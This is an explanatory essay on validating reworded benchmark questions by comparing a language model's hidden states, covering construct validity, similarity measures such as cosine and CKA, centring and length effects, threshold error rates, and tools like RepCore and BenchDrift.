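# Checking paraphrased evaluation items by comparing a model's internal representations

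## What it means for two wordings to test the same thing

A language model is a system that learns to predict the next word in a text. Researchers find out what a model can do mostly by giving it benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) points out that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as general capabilities, so a model that scores well on mathematics problems counts as good at mathematics. Kearns also cites studies in which paraphrasing the questions drastically changed the scores.

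An evaluator can ask every question in several wordings, but someone then has to check that each new version is still the same question. Human readers can do this, but it is slow and expensive. One proposed shortcut is to compare the model's internal states on the two wordings and accept the pair if the states are close enough.

An item, in what follows, is one question in an evaluation together with the answer that counts as correct. A paraphrase is a rewording that aims to keep the item's meaning and its correct answer. A near-miss rewrite shares most of its words with the original but asks something different. Here is one item with a rewording of each kind:

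- Original: "A shop sells 40 lamps on Monday and 15 fewer on Tuesday. How many lamps does it sell on Tuesday?" (25)
- Paraphrase: "Lamp sales at a store came to 40 on Monday and dropped by 15 the next day. What was Tuesday's figure?" (25)
- Near-miss rewrite: "A shop sells 40 lamps on Monday, 15 fewer than on Tuesday. How many lamps does it sell on Tuesday?" (55)

The near-miss rewrite drops one "and", adds one "than", and turns the subtraction into an addition. The evaluator runs the original and a rewording through the model, records the internal states, computes a similarity score, and accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold. For this check to work, the paraphrase must score high although it shares few words with the original, and the near-miss rewrite must score low although it shares nearly all of them. Whether this happens in real models has to be tested.

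### What there is to compare inside a model

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector, partly by mixing in information from other tokens, which in most current models means only earlier ones. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, and it uses these probabilities to generate the answer one token at a time.

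The lamp item and its paraphrase have different numbers of tokens in a different order, so their hidden states can't be matched one to one. Pooling avoids this problem by reducing each text's hidden states to one vector. The evaluator either averages them or keeps only the last token's hidden state, which can draw on all the tokens before it. Both methods lose information. In an average over about twenty-five tokens, for example, "than" may contribute very little.

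Other tools extract more specific information from the same vectors. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from hidden states, for instance whether Tuesday's sales were higher or lower than Monday's. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last, to see which token the model would favour if it stopped there. It might show "25" as the top token from halfway through the layers for one wording, and only near the last layer for the other.

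Activation patching is an intervention in which the researcher copies hidden states from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. If copying states from the original's run into the near-miss rewrite's run changes the answer from 55 to 25, those states carry information that determines the answer.

KL divergence compares a model's outputs by measuring how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. It also detects differences that don't change the answer. For example, a model may favour "25" on both wordings, but with 90% probability on one and 60% on the other.

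### Three senses of "the same question"

Two wordings can be the same question because they have the same correct answer, because a competent reader would think they mean the same thing, or because they test the same ability in the model. These are separate claims, though all three probably hold for the lamp item and its paraphrase.

A shared answer is weak evidence that two wordings test the same thing. If a shop sells 50 lamps on Monday and half as many on Tuesday, it sells 25 on Tuesday, but many unrelated questions also have the answer 25. In a multiple-choice test with four options, two unrelated questions will have the same correct letter about a quarter of the time. Questions with the same meaning can also have different entries in the answer key, because shuffling the options can move the correct letter from B to D without changing the question for a reader.

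Most people would say that two wordings test the same thing if they have the same meaning, but applying that standard takes care. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological tests on language models, describes a case in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that earlier work had reported for GPT models. That change leaves the meaning intact. But the review also lists replacing an opaque container with a transparent one among the "seemingly trivial" alterations that disrupt models' performance on theory-of-mind tests (stories in which the model has to track what a character believes). A character who can see into the container has no reason to hold a false belief about its contents, so the right answer changes too, which makes this a near-miss rewrite in the terms used here. A model that fails on it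 has overlooked a real difference, which is the opposite fault from reacting to an irrelevant change of labels.

Two wordings can also differ in the ability they test. If the original lamp problem appeared word for word in the model's training data, the model might recall "25" for the original but have to work out the paraphrase. Readers would find the two wordings identical in meaning, and the correct answers would agree, but the original would test memory and the paraphrase arithmetic. Lin counts this kind of contamination among the standard threats to the meaning of a score. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) raised a similar concern about tests for people in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. In their example, many students' errors on a mathematics test turn out to come from misreading the questions, which changes what a low score implies. A paraphrase of the lamp problem in stiff legal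 English could likewise cause some models, but not others, to fail by misreading it.

Two items can also differ in content and still test the same ability. "A shop sells 60 chairs on Monday and 20 fewer on Tuesday" has different objects, numbers and answer from the lamp question, but it very likely tests the same ability.

Looking inside the model is attractive because it seems to measure the ability itself, which neither an answer key nor a careful reader can observe. Psychologists would call this response-process evidence, which Lin defines as evidence that the mechanisms behind the answers match those assumed by the intended interpretation of the score. But Freiesleben (2026) notes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that research on model internals has mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a particular place, a particular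 bridge or the addition of numbers, and has not shown robust links between internal structures and complex capabilities like reasoning. So nobody can yet identify which part of a hidden state represents the ability. A general similarity score compares everything in the vector at once, including topic, style, length and, if it is represented there, the ability.

### What psychological testing requires of two versions

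Test makers have long used interchangeable versions of a test because they cannot give every candidate the same paper. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines alternate forms as versions of a test that measure the same construct in the same way, follow the same specifications and come with the same directions. A construct is the concept or characteristic the test is supposed to measure.

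The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) classifies such versions by how similar their makers have shown them to be. Parallel forms have equal average scores, equal spread and equal correlations with other measures in any given population. Equivalent forms differ in these statistics, but a conversion table corrects for the differences. Comparable forms are highly similar in content, but nobody has demonstrated that they are statistically similar. A newly paraphrased benchmark is at best a comparable form. Even professional test makers do not produce strictly parallel forms. Lord (1964) observed in *Rigorously and Nonrigorously Parallel Test Forms* that forms used interchangeably will not be rigorously parallel in practice, however much effort goes into making them.

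The concept of parallel forms applies to whole tests and populations of test-takers, so it doesn't fit single items well. If rewording all 100 items in a benchmark changes ten answers from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, the model's score stays the same. But there are twenty flips, where a flip is a change between right and wrong when only an item's wording changes.

Measurement invariance is a stricter idea and comes closer to what an evaluator wants. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the definition that Meredith published in 1993. Write X for the score on an item, ξ for the ability behind it and g for a group. The item is invariant if

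F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every score, every level of ability y and every group, where F is the cumulative distribution of the score. In words, once the ability is fixed, group membership makes no further difference to the score. A simple model of the score shows what can go wrong: X = α + λξ + ε. Here λ, the factor loading, is how strongly the item responds to the ability, α is a constant that makes the item easier or harder, and ε is noise. Either α or λ may differ between groups.

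Researchers usually apply this test to groups of people, but they also use it to compare versions of a questionnaire. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats* applies it to web and paper versions of a tobacco dependence scale. *Establishing the Structural Validity, Language‐Based Performance, and Convergent Validity* compares 275 people who answered a questionnaire on caregiver strain in English with 236 who answered in Spanish. The answers loaded in much the same way onto one common factor, which suggests that both versions measure the same thing. However, the thresholds between response options did not match, so a given score need not mean the same level of strain in both languages.

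For paraphrases, let g be the wording. Two equally able models should then have the same chance of answering correctly, whichever wording each gets. A clumsy paraphrase that lowers every model's score by a few points shifts α. One that mostly rewards a large vocabulary lowers λ, which is worse because the item has begun to measure something else. To detect either fault, an evaluator needs many models and an estimate of each one's ability from other items. It is unclear what a fair sample of models would be. Sühr and colleagues count some 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, many of them derived from a very small number of original models.

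They also warn that invariance cannot be assumed even from one language model to another. Two wordings that test the same thing in one model may not do so in another, so the result of any check that uses a single model's hidden states may not hold for other models.

Establishing that two wordings test the same thing serves construct validity, the accumulated evidence that a score supports the interpretation people give it. The term comes from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl, who both sat on the committee, explained the idea at length in their 1955 article and insisted that one validates a principle for making inferences from a test, not the test itself. Similarly, a claim that two wordings are equivalent is incomplete unless it specifies what the evaluation is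 meant to measure.

### Four outcomes and one hard case

Running each pair of wordings through the model shows whether their hidden states are close or far apart and whether the answers agree. Each of the four possible outcomes has more than one explanation.

| | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| States close | The paraphrase is faithful and the model treats both wordings alike. Or the rewording is a near-miss and the model has overlooked the change. | The paraphrase is faithful, but the model was near a tipping point and a slight internal difference decided the answer. Or the rewording is a near-miss, the model noticed, and the similarity score did not register it. |
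| States far | The paraphrase is faithful and differs mainly in style, length or vocabulary. Or the model reaches one answer by two routes, such as recall and calculation. Or the questions differ and the answers happen to agree. | The rewording asks something else. Or the paraphrase is faithful and the model is brittle: its answer depends on wording that should not matter. |

Even the cell that looks safest, where the states are close and the answers agree, can contain faulty pairs. A model that overlooks the word "than" will process the near-miss lamp problem much as it processed the original and answer 25 to both. The evaluator then accepts a faulty pair because the model made a mistake. Since the check relies on the model being tested, a weak model may well let through more bad rewordings than a strong one.

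The hardest case to interpret is when the model's internal states and answers both differ between wordings. Either the paraphrase is faulty or the model is brittle, and the measurement is the same in both cases. Cronbach and Meehl described the general problem. If two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected, they wrote, "there is no way to know whether the fault lies" in one test, in the other, or in the formulation of the construct. Freiesleben discusses the same problem in benchmarks whose results conflict with theory, and thinks we should often doubt the benchmark first because benchmark design is still immature.

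Applied to paraphrases, that advice would mean suspecting the rewording first. This seems a sensible enough way to choose which pairs to inspect, but it is a dangerous way to choose which to delete. An evaluator who deletes every pair with distant internal states and different answers will remove some faulty paraphrases, but also the cases in which a harmless change of wording changed the model's answer, so the remaining pairs will make the model look more consistent than it is.

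How much it matters that a model's answer changes with the wording depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and recommends measuring the target phenomenon and nothing else, which supports keeping sensitivity to wording out of an arithmetic score. But it also recommends including items that test known weaknesses of language models, such as questions repeated in different phrasings. Someone who wants to know whether a model can subtract may reasonably treat these changes in its answers as noise, but someone deciding whether to rely on the model needs to count them, because its users will phrase things however they like.

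Evidence from outside the model can help show whether it answers two wordings differently because the meaning changed or because the model is brittle. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 rephrase the items of three questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, corrected the rewordings by hand, and gave both versions to 17 models. They suspected that some rewordings still shifted the meaning slightly, so they also gave both versions to 150 people and compared the models' consistency with theirs. Most models fell within the human range. A few small models fell below it on the racism scale, and brittleness is the likelier explanation for those, since the same rewordings affected people's answers less.

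Reversing the order of the answer options does not change the meaning, so the authors expected nearly perfect consistency, but one model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism scale. These are attitude questions without correct answers, so the results do not carry over directly to items like the lamp problem. The method does carry over, because a human baseline provides a judgement of the paraphrase that does not depend on the model under test, which the hidden states alone cannot provide.

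### What a certificate would owe its user

Accepting a pair means treating its two wordings as interchangeable, and that judgment is useful only if the check's error rates are known. The check makes a false acceptance when it passes a rewording that tests something else, and a false rejection when it fails one that tests the same thing. An evaluator can estimate both rates only on pairs that people have already labeled faithful or faulty without consulting the model.

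A single accuracy figure is not enough to evaluate the check. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 rewordings, 900 faithful and 100 faulty, and the model flips on 90 of the faithful ones. The check rejects 80 of the faulty rewordings and 90 of the faithful ones, so its false acceptance rate is 20% and its false rejection rate is 10%. Even at these seemingly tolerable rates, the check would discard two thirds of the model's real failures if 60 of the 90 wrongly rejected pairs were flips. The flip rate among the remaining faithful pairs would then drop from 10% to under 4%. The false rejection rate therefore has to be reported separately for items on which the model flips.

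The share of accepted pairs that are faulty also depends on how many of the rewordings were faulty to begin with. With the numbers above, that share is about 2%. If half the rewordings were faulty, as might happen with a poor paraphrasing program, it would rise to 18%, even with the same error rates. A stricter threshold would lower it but would also reject more valid pairs. Both error rates apply only to one combination of model, layer, pooling method, threshold and kind of rewording, so an evaluator who changes any of these has to measure them again. No published study appears to have measured them for the whole procedure, so evaluators have to judge it from experiments on its parts.

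## How the comparison would be computed

There is no standard recipe for the check, but researchers who study hidden states already carry out most of the operations it needs. An evaluator would:

1. Choose a layer, the tokens whose hidden states to use, and a pooling method.
2. Run the original and the rewording through the model separately and record those hidden states.
3. Subtract the average hidden state of a large set of other texts, to remove what all texts have in common.
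4. Compute a similarity score for the pair.
5. Compute the same score between the original and some near-miss rewrites, and between the original and unrelated items.
6. Take pairs that people have labelled faithful or faulty, and find a threshold that gives acceptable rates of false acceptance and false rejection.
7. Measure both rates again on labelled pairs that played no part in any earlier choice.

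The last three steps take the most effort because people have to write and label the rewordings. Without these steps, the evaluator cannot tell whether the number from the comparison is high.

### Layer, tokens and pooling

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, produces 29 vectors for every token, counting the one that enters the first layer. Similar vectors in late layers may not indicate similar meaning, even though those layers are closest to the answer. In *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), the distance between two hidden states tracked the difference between the model's next-token predictions in later layers but not in early ones. These predictions can be similar even when the questions have different meanings. For example, a model may be likely to begin its answer to almost any arithmetic question with "The" or "To".

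Researchers studying meaning tend to look at the middle layers. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) compared programs that solve the same problem in different programming languages. They used the layer nearest the middle because earlier work had found that shared meaning peaks around there. The best layer also depends on how the states are extracted. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared hidden states with the way eight models associate words. The match was best in early-to-middle layers when the prompt focused on a word's meaning, and in later layers when the researchers averaged a word's states over many natural sentences. Because the best layer varies, it makes sense to tune it on labelled pairs.

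The choice of tokens matters because benchmarks usually put the same instructions in front of each question. In a model where each token draws only on the tokens before it, those instructions get the same hidden states whatever question follows. If a prompt has 75 tokens of instructions and then 25 of question, three quarters of the hidden states in the average are identical for every item. The evaluator should therefore average over the question's tokens only. Using the last token alone also avoids this problem, but that token is often a question mark.

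### Scores for pairs and scores for sets

Write x and y for the pooled vectors of the two wordings. Cosine similarity is

cos(x, y) = x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖x‖ is the length of x. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores how long the vectors are. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points:

d(x, y) = ‖x − y‖ = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

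It is 0 for identical vectors and has no upper limit.

CKA compares two whole sets. Stack the vectors of n original items as the rows of a matrix X, and those of their rewordings, in the same order, as the rows of Y. Then subtract from each column its average. The linear version, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) sets it out, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is high when items that lie close together in one set also lie close together in the other. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between two tables of pairwise similarities, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

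CKA can't score a single pair of wordings, because subtracting the average from one item leaves only zeros. With two items, the result is always exactly 1, whatever the rewordings mean.

It can also stay high when some items in a larger set have changed meaning. Suppose there are 100 items and each hidden state has just two numbers, 3 or −3 for the topic (shops or trains) and 1 or −1 for the operation (subtract or add), with 25 items in each of the four combinations. Someone rewords all 100. The states stay exactly as they were except in eight items, two from each combination, where the rewording has swapped adding and subtracting. XᵀX and YᵀY then both have 900 and 100 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. XᵀY has 900 and 84, because the operation agrees in 92 items and disagrees in 8. So

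CKA = (900² + 84²) / (900² + 100²) = 817,056 / 820,000 ≈ 0.996

The CKA score is almost perfect even though eight of the 100 rewordings are faulty. Cosine similarity, computed pair by pair, identifies the faulty ones, because it is 0.8 for each of them and 1 for all the others. If the rewording had swapped the operation in all 100 items, CKA would have been exactly 1, because rotating or reflecting a whole set of representations does not change it. That property is useful for comparing two networks, whose coordinates have no common meaning, but here it hides a change that affects every item in the same way.

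CKA can also be misleadingly low. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes a demonstration in which moving a single data point in one of two identical sets reduced CKA to almost zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. The usual CKA estimate can also be inflated when the set is small, which is why *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also lists an unbiased version. CKA may be informative about a whole benchmark, but accepting or rejecting individual rewordings requires a score for each pair.

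### Why raw scores are close to 1

Suppose the lamp item has the pooled vector (10, 1, 0), its paraphrase (10, 0.8, 0.3) and the near-miss rewrite (10, −0.9, 0.2). Suppose also that the average over many other texts is (10, 0, 0). The scores against the original are:

| | Raw cosine | Cosine after subtracting (10, 0, 0) | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
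| Near-miss rewrite | 0.982 | −0.98 | 1.91 |

The second number, where the two questions differ, has opposite signs in the original and the near-miss rewrite. Their raw cosine is still 0.982 because the 10 shared by every text dominates the calculation. Subtracting the shared part makes the difference obvious. It doesn't change the Euclidean distance, since subtracting the same vector from two points leaves them equally far apart.

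Real hidden states often have such a shared offset. Researchers call this anisotropy, meaning that the vectors point in a narrow range of directions. Diera and colleagues measured it by averaging the cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs of programs. The average ranged across layers from 0.74 to 0.97 in the coding model CodeLlama and from 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder. In the layers with the highest averages, a score of 0.95 between two wordings would mean very little, because two programs picked at random can score as high.

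The offset varies a lot between models. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), the average cosine between the last hidden states of different prompts was around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model but around 0.8 for Pythia. The offset also depends on how the states are extracted. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports average cosines for ten sentences on unrelated subjects in Mamba, a language model that carries a running internal state instead of attending to earlier tokens. The average was 0.9999 using Mamba's final state and 0.453 using the average of its token outputs. A threshold such as 0.9 therefore can't be carried over from one model or pooling method to another.

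The evaluator has to compute the average to subtract from texts other than the two being compared. Centring two vectors on their own average makes them point in exactly opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 even if they come from perfect paraphrases. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) gives the general result that if K vectors have equal length after being centred on their own average, their mean pairwise cosine is −1/(K − 1), whatever the original vectors were.

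Centring also separates near-miss rewrites from paraphrases less well than the example suggests. All three lamp wordings are about a shop, lamps and two days of the week, and subtracting a general average over other texts would not remove that shared topic. If a fourth number represents topic, and is 3 in all three wordings and 0 in the general average, the centred cosines become 0.99 for the paraphrase and 0.82 for the near-miss rewrite. The paraphrase still scores higher, but most of the gap is gone.

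*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tests whether the distances between a model's states for 169 demographic categories match survey data. Centring the states by subtracting their shared direction raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301. Within groups of the same type, however, it lowered the correlation in all three groups for which there are figures, for example from 0.455 to 0.375. Telling a paraphrase from a near-miss rewrite also means comparing closely related items, so an evaluator should test whether centring helps.

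Length causes a further distortion. When a text's vector is an average over its tokens, the parts that differ from token to token partly cancel out and the shared offset does not, so longer texts end up closer to the offset and to each other. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the approximate expected cosine between two unrelated texts of m and n tokens:

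E[cos] ≈ 1 / √( (1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n) )

Here ρ is the strength of the token-to-token variation relative to the shared offset. In a simulation with random vectors, ρ was about 41, which gives an expected cosine of 0.38 for two unrelated texts of 25 tokens and 0.71 for two of 100 tokens, even though the longer texts are no more similar in content. In four coding models, the ratio of the two texts' lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in measured similarity between Python programs and programs in other languages. The effect was smaller but still clear for English sentences and their translations in Mistral-7B, at 23% for French and 33% for German.

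Paraphrases are often longer or shorter than the original, while near-miss rewrites tend to keep its length. The evaluator should therefore match lengths in the comparison pairs, or at least report them. Diera and colleagues centred their vectors and compared only programs of 200 to 800 characters.

Mitra and Kumar's own remedy is to replace the cosine with CKA, using the tokens of the two texts as rows. The rows have to correspond, so they kept only tokens that occur in both texts. That would suit this check poorly, because a near-miss rewrite shares nearly all its tokens with the original, while a good paraphrase may share very few. Their scores for English and French also averaged 0.9997, which leaves almost no room to separate good rewordings from bad. Their printed formula omits the centring step, so the shared offset may again account for part of that figure.

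### How the choice of metric changes the result

*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compares distances between prompts at successive layers. Raw Euclidean distance generally grew with depth for meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and strings of random tokens alike, mostly because all the vectors get longer. Centred cosine distance showed differences of topic and meaning in the same models.

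*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average state in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, grew from a length of 35 at the start of the model to 379 at the end. A Euclidean distance of 10 might therefore be large in an early layer and negligible in a late one, so each layer would need its own threshold.

Two reasonable measures can also rank the same pairs in opposite orders, which is a more serious problem for the check. For *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) built a set of 1,200 sentences that express 40 simple meanings, such as "hot", in five languages. Some sentences were close translations of each other, while others expressed the same meaning freely, as in "the object is hot" and "It has a very high temperature". Ideally, sentences with the same meaning would be closest together, followed by those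 with related meanings, such as hot and warm, and then unrelated ones.

Under raw cosine similarity, this order appeared at only two layers across the four models he tested, both in Gemma 4 E4B. When he averaged over tokens, centred the vectors and removed the five to eight directions in which they varied most, it appeared at 19% of layers in Gemma and 76% in Qwen 2.5 3B. Much of what he removed encoded the language of the sentence, so an English-only benchmark might need less correction. These results compare averages over whole categories of pairs, so many individual pairs could be in the wrong order even at a layer where the averages are in the right order.

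Godoy Ortiz also tried Mahalanobis distance, which resembles Euclidean distance but gives less weight to directions in which hidden states usually vary a lot. Close translations were again the nearest pairs, but free rewordings of one meaning were the farthest apart, beyond even sentences about different subjects, at 84% to 100% of layers in the uncorrected states. An evaluator who used this measure would reject many good paraphrases and prefer unrelated questions to them.

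*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks 24 similarity measures across 14 network architectures and seven datasets. Each of its six tests starts with models whose similarity is known or can be inferred. For instance, models trained on correct labels should resemble each other more than they resemble models trained on random labels, and a good measure should reflect that. ReSi doesn't establish which measure to use on individual pairs, because none of its tests involves rewording and every measure compares two whole sets of states. Its method is still the right one to copy. The evaluator decides beforehand which pairs should be closer, faithful paraphrases or near-miss rewrites, and keeps only a measure that puts them in that order.

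One theoretical result suggests that the choice of metric may matter less than all this implies, but it doesn't cover comparisons of two texts in one network. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that a loose measure of alignment and a strict one lead to the same conclusion about two different networks solving the same task, provided the task is sufficiently hard and both networks are as small as it allows. Nobody has shown that large language models are minimal in this sense.

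### Why the check needs a threshold

No paraphrase would pass the simpler test of producing exactly the same hidden state as the original. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard language models that read from left to right, two different prompts almost surely give different last-token states. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the model's random starting weights. Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical input vectors.

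The proof relies on the smoothness of the model's operations. For any two different prompts, the parameter settings that give them the same state form a set of zero volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. Random initialisation misses that set, and ordinary training steps don't move the parameters into it.

The proof treats states as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in practice. They compared all pairs of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion, in six models and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to the model's output probabilities, so requiring identical outputs would not work either.

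A single extra comma is enough to change the model's internal state, so two states have to count as the same when they are close enough. The evaluator has to choose that threshold by looking at labelled pairs, because the mathematics doesn't determine one.

With 29 layers, two pooling methods and three measures, there are 174 versions of the check, and whichever does best on a small set of labelled pairs will do so partly by luck. The chosen version should therefore be tested on held-out pairs. All rewordings of one item should go on the same side of the split, or the evaluator will be testing on questions that helped to set the threshold. The held-out set also needs a fair number of faulty pairs. Even if the check catches all of 100 faulty rewordings, its actual false acceptance rate could still be almost 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

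### The theoretical case for comparing states

The best argument for the check is that each layer of a model computes only from the hidden states of the layer before it. If two wordings had the same number of tokens and identical hidden states at every position of some layer, the later layers would compute the same thing for both and give the same probabilities for the first token of the answer. That is enough for a multiple-choice item answered with one letter. A longer answer needs a stronger condition, because each new token also passes through the early layers, where the two prompts may still differ.

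The real check departs from all of these assumptions. The states are never identical, and the wordings usually differ in length. Pooling discards the positions, so two texts can have the same average even if their states are in a different order. If the evaluator keeps only the last token's state at a middle layer, the later layers can still use the states of other tokens, which may differ between the wordings. Because the computation is smooth, states that are close enough should lead to close outputs, but how close they must be depends on the model, and a small difference can change the answer.

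Identical computation also would not prove that the two texts mean the same to a reader. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) uses a technique from earlier work on image classifiers. The technique starts with random noise and adjusts it until the network's internal state at a chosen layer is almost the same as for a real photograph. From that layer on, the network processes both images nearly alike, though the procedure doesn't require the adjusted image to look like the photograph. Text is harder to adjust this way because it consists of separate tokens, but the near-miss lamp question would be a mild case of the same effect for any model that overlooks the word "than".

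Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, offer a formal link between states and behaviour. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations of an input X, for example the states of two different networks looking at the same picture. They count as representationally similar if neither contains information about X that the other lacks:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

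Two representations are functionally similar for a task Y if they meet the definition of representational similarity with Y in place of X. The theorem is that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on X. This is because representations that agree on everything about X also agree on anything that can be worked out from X.

A more practical version counts only the information that some family of predictors, such as all linear maps, can extract. It requires that applying two members of the family in sequence gives another member, and that the states are a fixed function of the input. The implication from similar representations to similar performance does not hold in reverse, because two networks can solve a task equally well while keeping different irrelevant details. Almudévar and Ortega saw both patterns in 12,459 comparisons between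 layers of image classifiers. They did not test transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

The theorem concerns two representations of the same input, but the paraphrase check uses one model's representations of two different inputs. One can make the check fit the theorem by letting X be the item's identity, such as its number in the benchmark. Then Z₁ is the model's state for the original wording of item X, Z₂ is its state for the rewording, and both are fixed functions of X, as the theorem requires.

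But the theorem doesn't carry over in any form that would justify accepting a particular pair. Different prompts get different states, so each state identifies its item, and with unlimited predictors the two sets of states contain the same information about X. That would be true even if someone had paired every original at random with an unrelated question. Limiting the predictors to linear maps makes the condition harder to meet, but a rewording that swapped addition and subtraction throughout could still satisfy it, as in the CKA example. The theorem also concerns predictors that someone could fit to the states, while an evaluator cares about the model's own answers. And for a single item, X has only one value, so there is nothing to predict.

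*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) comes somewhat closer to what an evaluator needs. It proves conditions under which the similarity of two models' representations is enough to determine whether they carry out the same algorithm. In a test with 600 small transformers built to recognise permutations by known methods, its score averaged 0.43 between different sorting-based methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The paper also compares GPT-2 with itself on two different tasks. This is nearly the comparison an evaluator would make, but it requires many inputs per task and prior knowledge of which parts of the model are used for each task. It could perhaps show whether a style of rewording changes the model's method across a benchmark, but not whether one reworded question is sound.

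### RepCore, a working use of hidden states on benchmark items

Evaluators already use hidden states for a related task, shortening benchmarks. In *Learning More from Less*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) present RepCore, which picks a few items to estimate a model's score on the full benchmark. They run the full benchmark on ten source models and record the final layer's hidden state at the last token of each answer. A small network, trained to predict whether the answer was correct, compresses these states to 32 numbers in a space shared by all ten models. RepCore averages the results for each item, groups the items by cosine similarity and keeps the most central item from each group. A new model answers only those items, and a simple regression estimates the rest.

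GSM8K is a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. With 20 selected items, the estimated ranking of models had a correlation of 0.872 with the true ranking, compared with 0.815 for 20 items chosen at random. The average error in a model's estimated score was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the random items.

This is good evidence that hidden states contain information about items that is useful for evaluation. It is weaker evidence for the paraphrase check, because items are close in RepCore when they challenge models in similar ways. Two different questions of the same type and difficulty may well be close. On one of the benchmarks, the main direction of variation in the compressed space correlated with difficulty at about 0.46.

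RepCore also reads the state after the model has answered, and it trains on whether the answer was right. A paraphrase check built the same way would tend to treat two wordings as different whenever the model answers only one of them correctly, even if the paraphrase is faithful, and those are the cases an evaluator most needs to keep. An evaluator could still use a trained, compressed space but would have to train it on human labels of faithful and faulty rewordings.

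### Who can run the check

The comparison takes little compute because the model only has to process each wording once, without generating an answer. It requires access to the model's hidden states, which the developers of closed models do not normally provide. Anyone can run the check on a model with downloadable weights, such as those in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For a closed model, the developer would have to run it or give an outside evaluator special access.

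RepCore avoids this problem by taking hidden states from its ten source models and only scores from the model under test. An evaluator could likewise screen paraphrases on several open models and then use them on a closed one. Agreement among the open models would be some reassurance, though the closed model could still respond differently to the two wordings.

Sharing hidden states is also risky when the test items are secret. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states at one layer by trying candidate tokens from left to right. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of about 28 seconds per prompt. The algorithm needs the states at all positions. Recovery from the last token's state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for it to future work. A developer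 who shares complete hidden states for a private benchmark has in effect shared the questions, so it would be safer to compute the similarity scores locally and share only those.

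## How far scores move when benchmark questions are reworded

Checking paraphrases is worthwhile only if rewording a question changes models' answers often enough to matter. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report in *The Wording Effect* that it does so very often. They built BenchDrift, an IBM tool that automatically rewords benchmark problems and records when a model's answer changes.

BenchDrift uses language models in four roles. A generator writes the rewordings. A validator checks whether someone who had never seen the original question would reach the same answer from the rewording alone, and BenchDrift discards rewordings that fail this check. The target model, the one under study, answers the original and each remaining rewording. A judge then marks the answers, treating "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same.

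Questions can be reworded in four ways. Linguistic changes alter the words or style, for example by making a sentence passive. Referential changes rename things, so that "the second book" becomes "the next book". Pragmatic changes alter the tone or setting, often by retelling the problem for a chef, a detective or another character. Structural changes reorganise the text by reordering paragraphs, adding whitespace or breaking the problem into explicit sub-questions.

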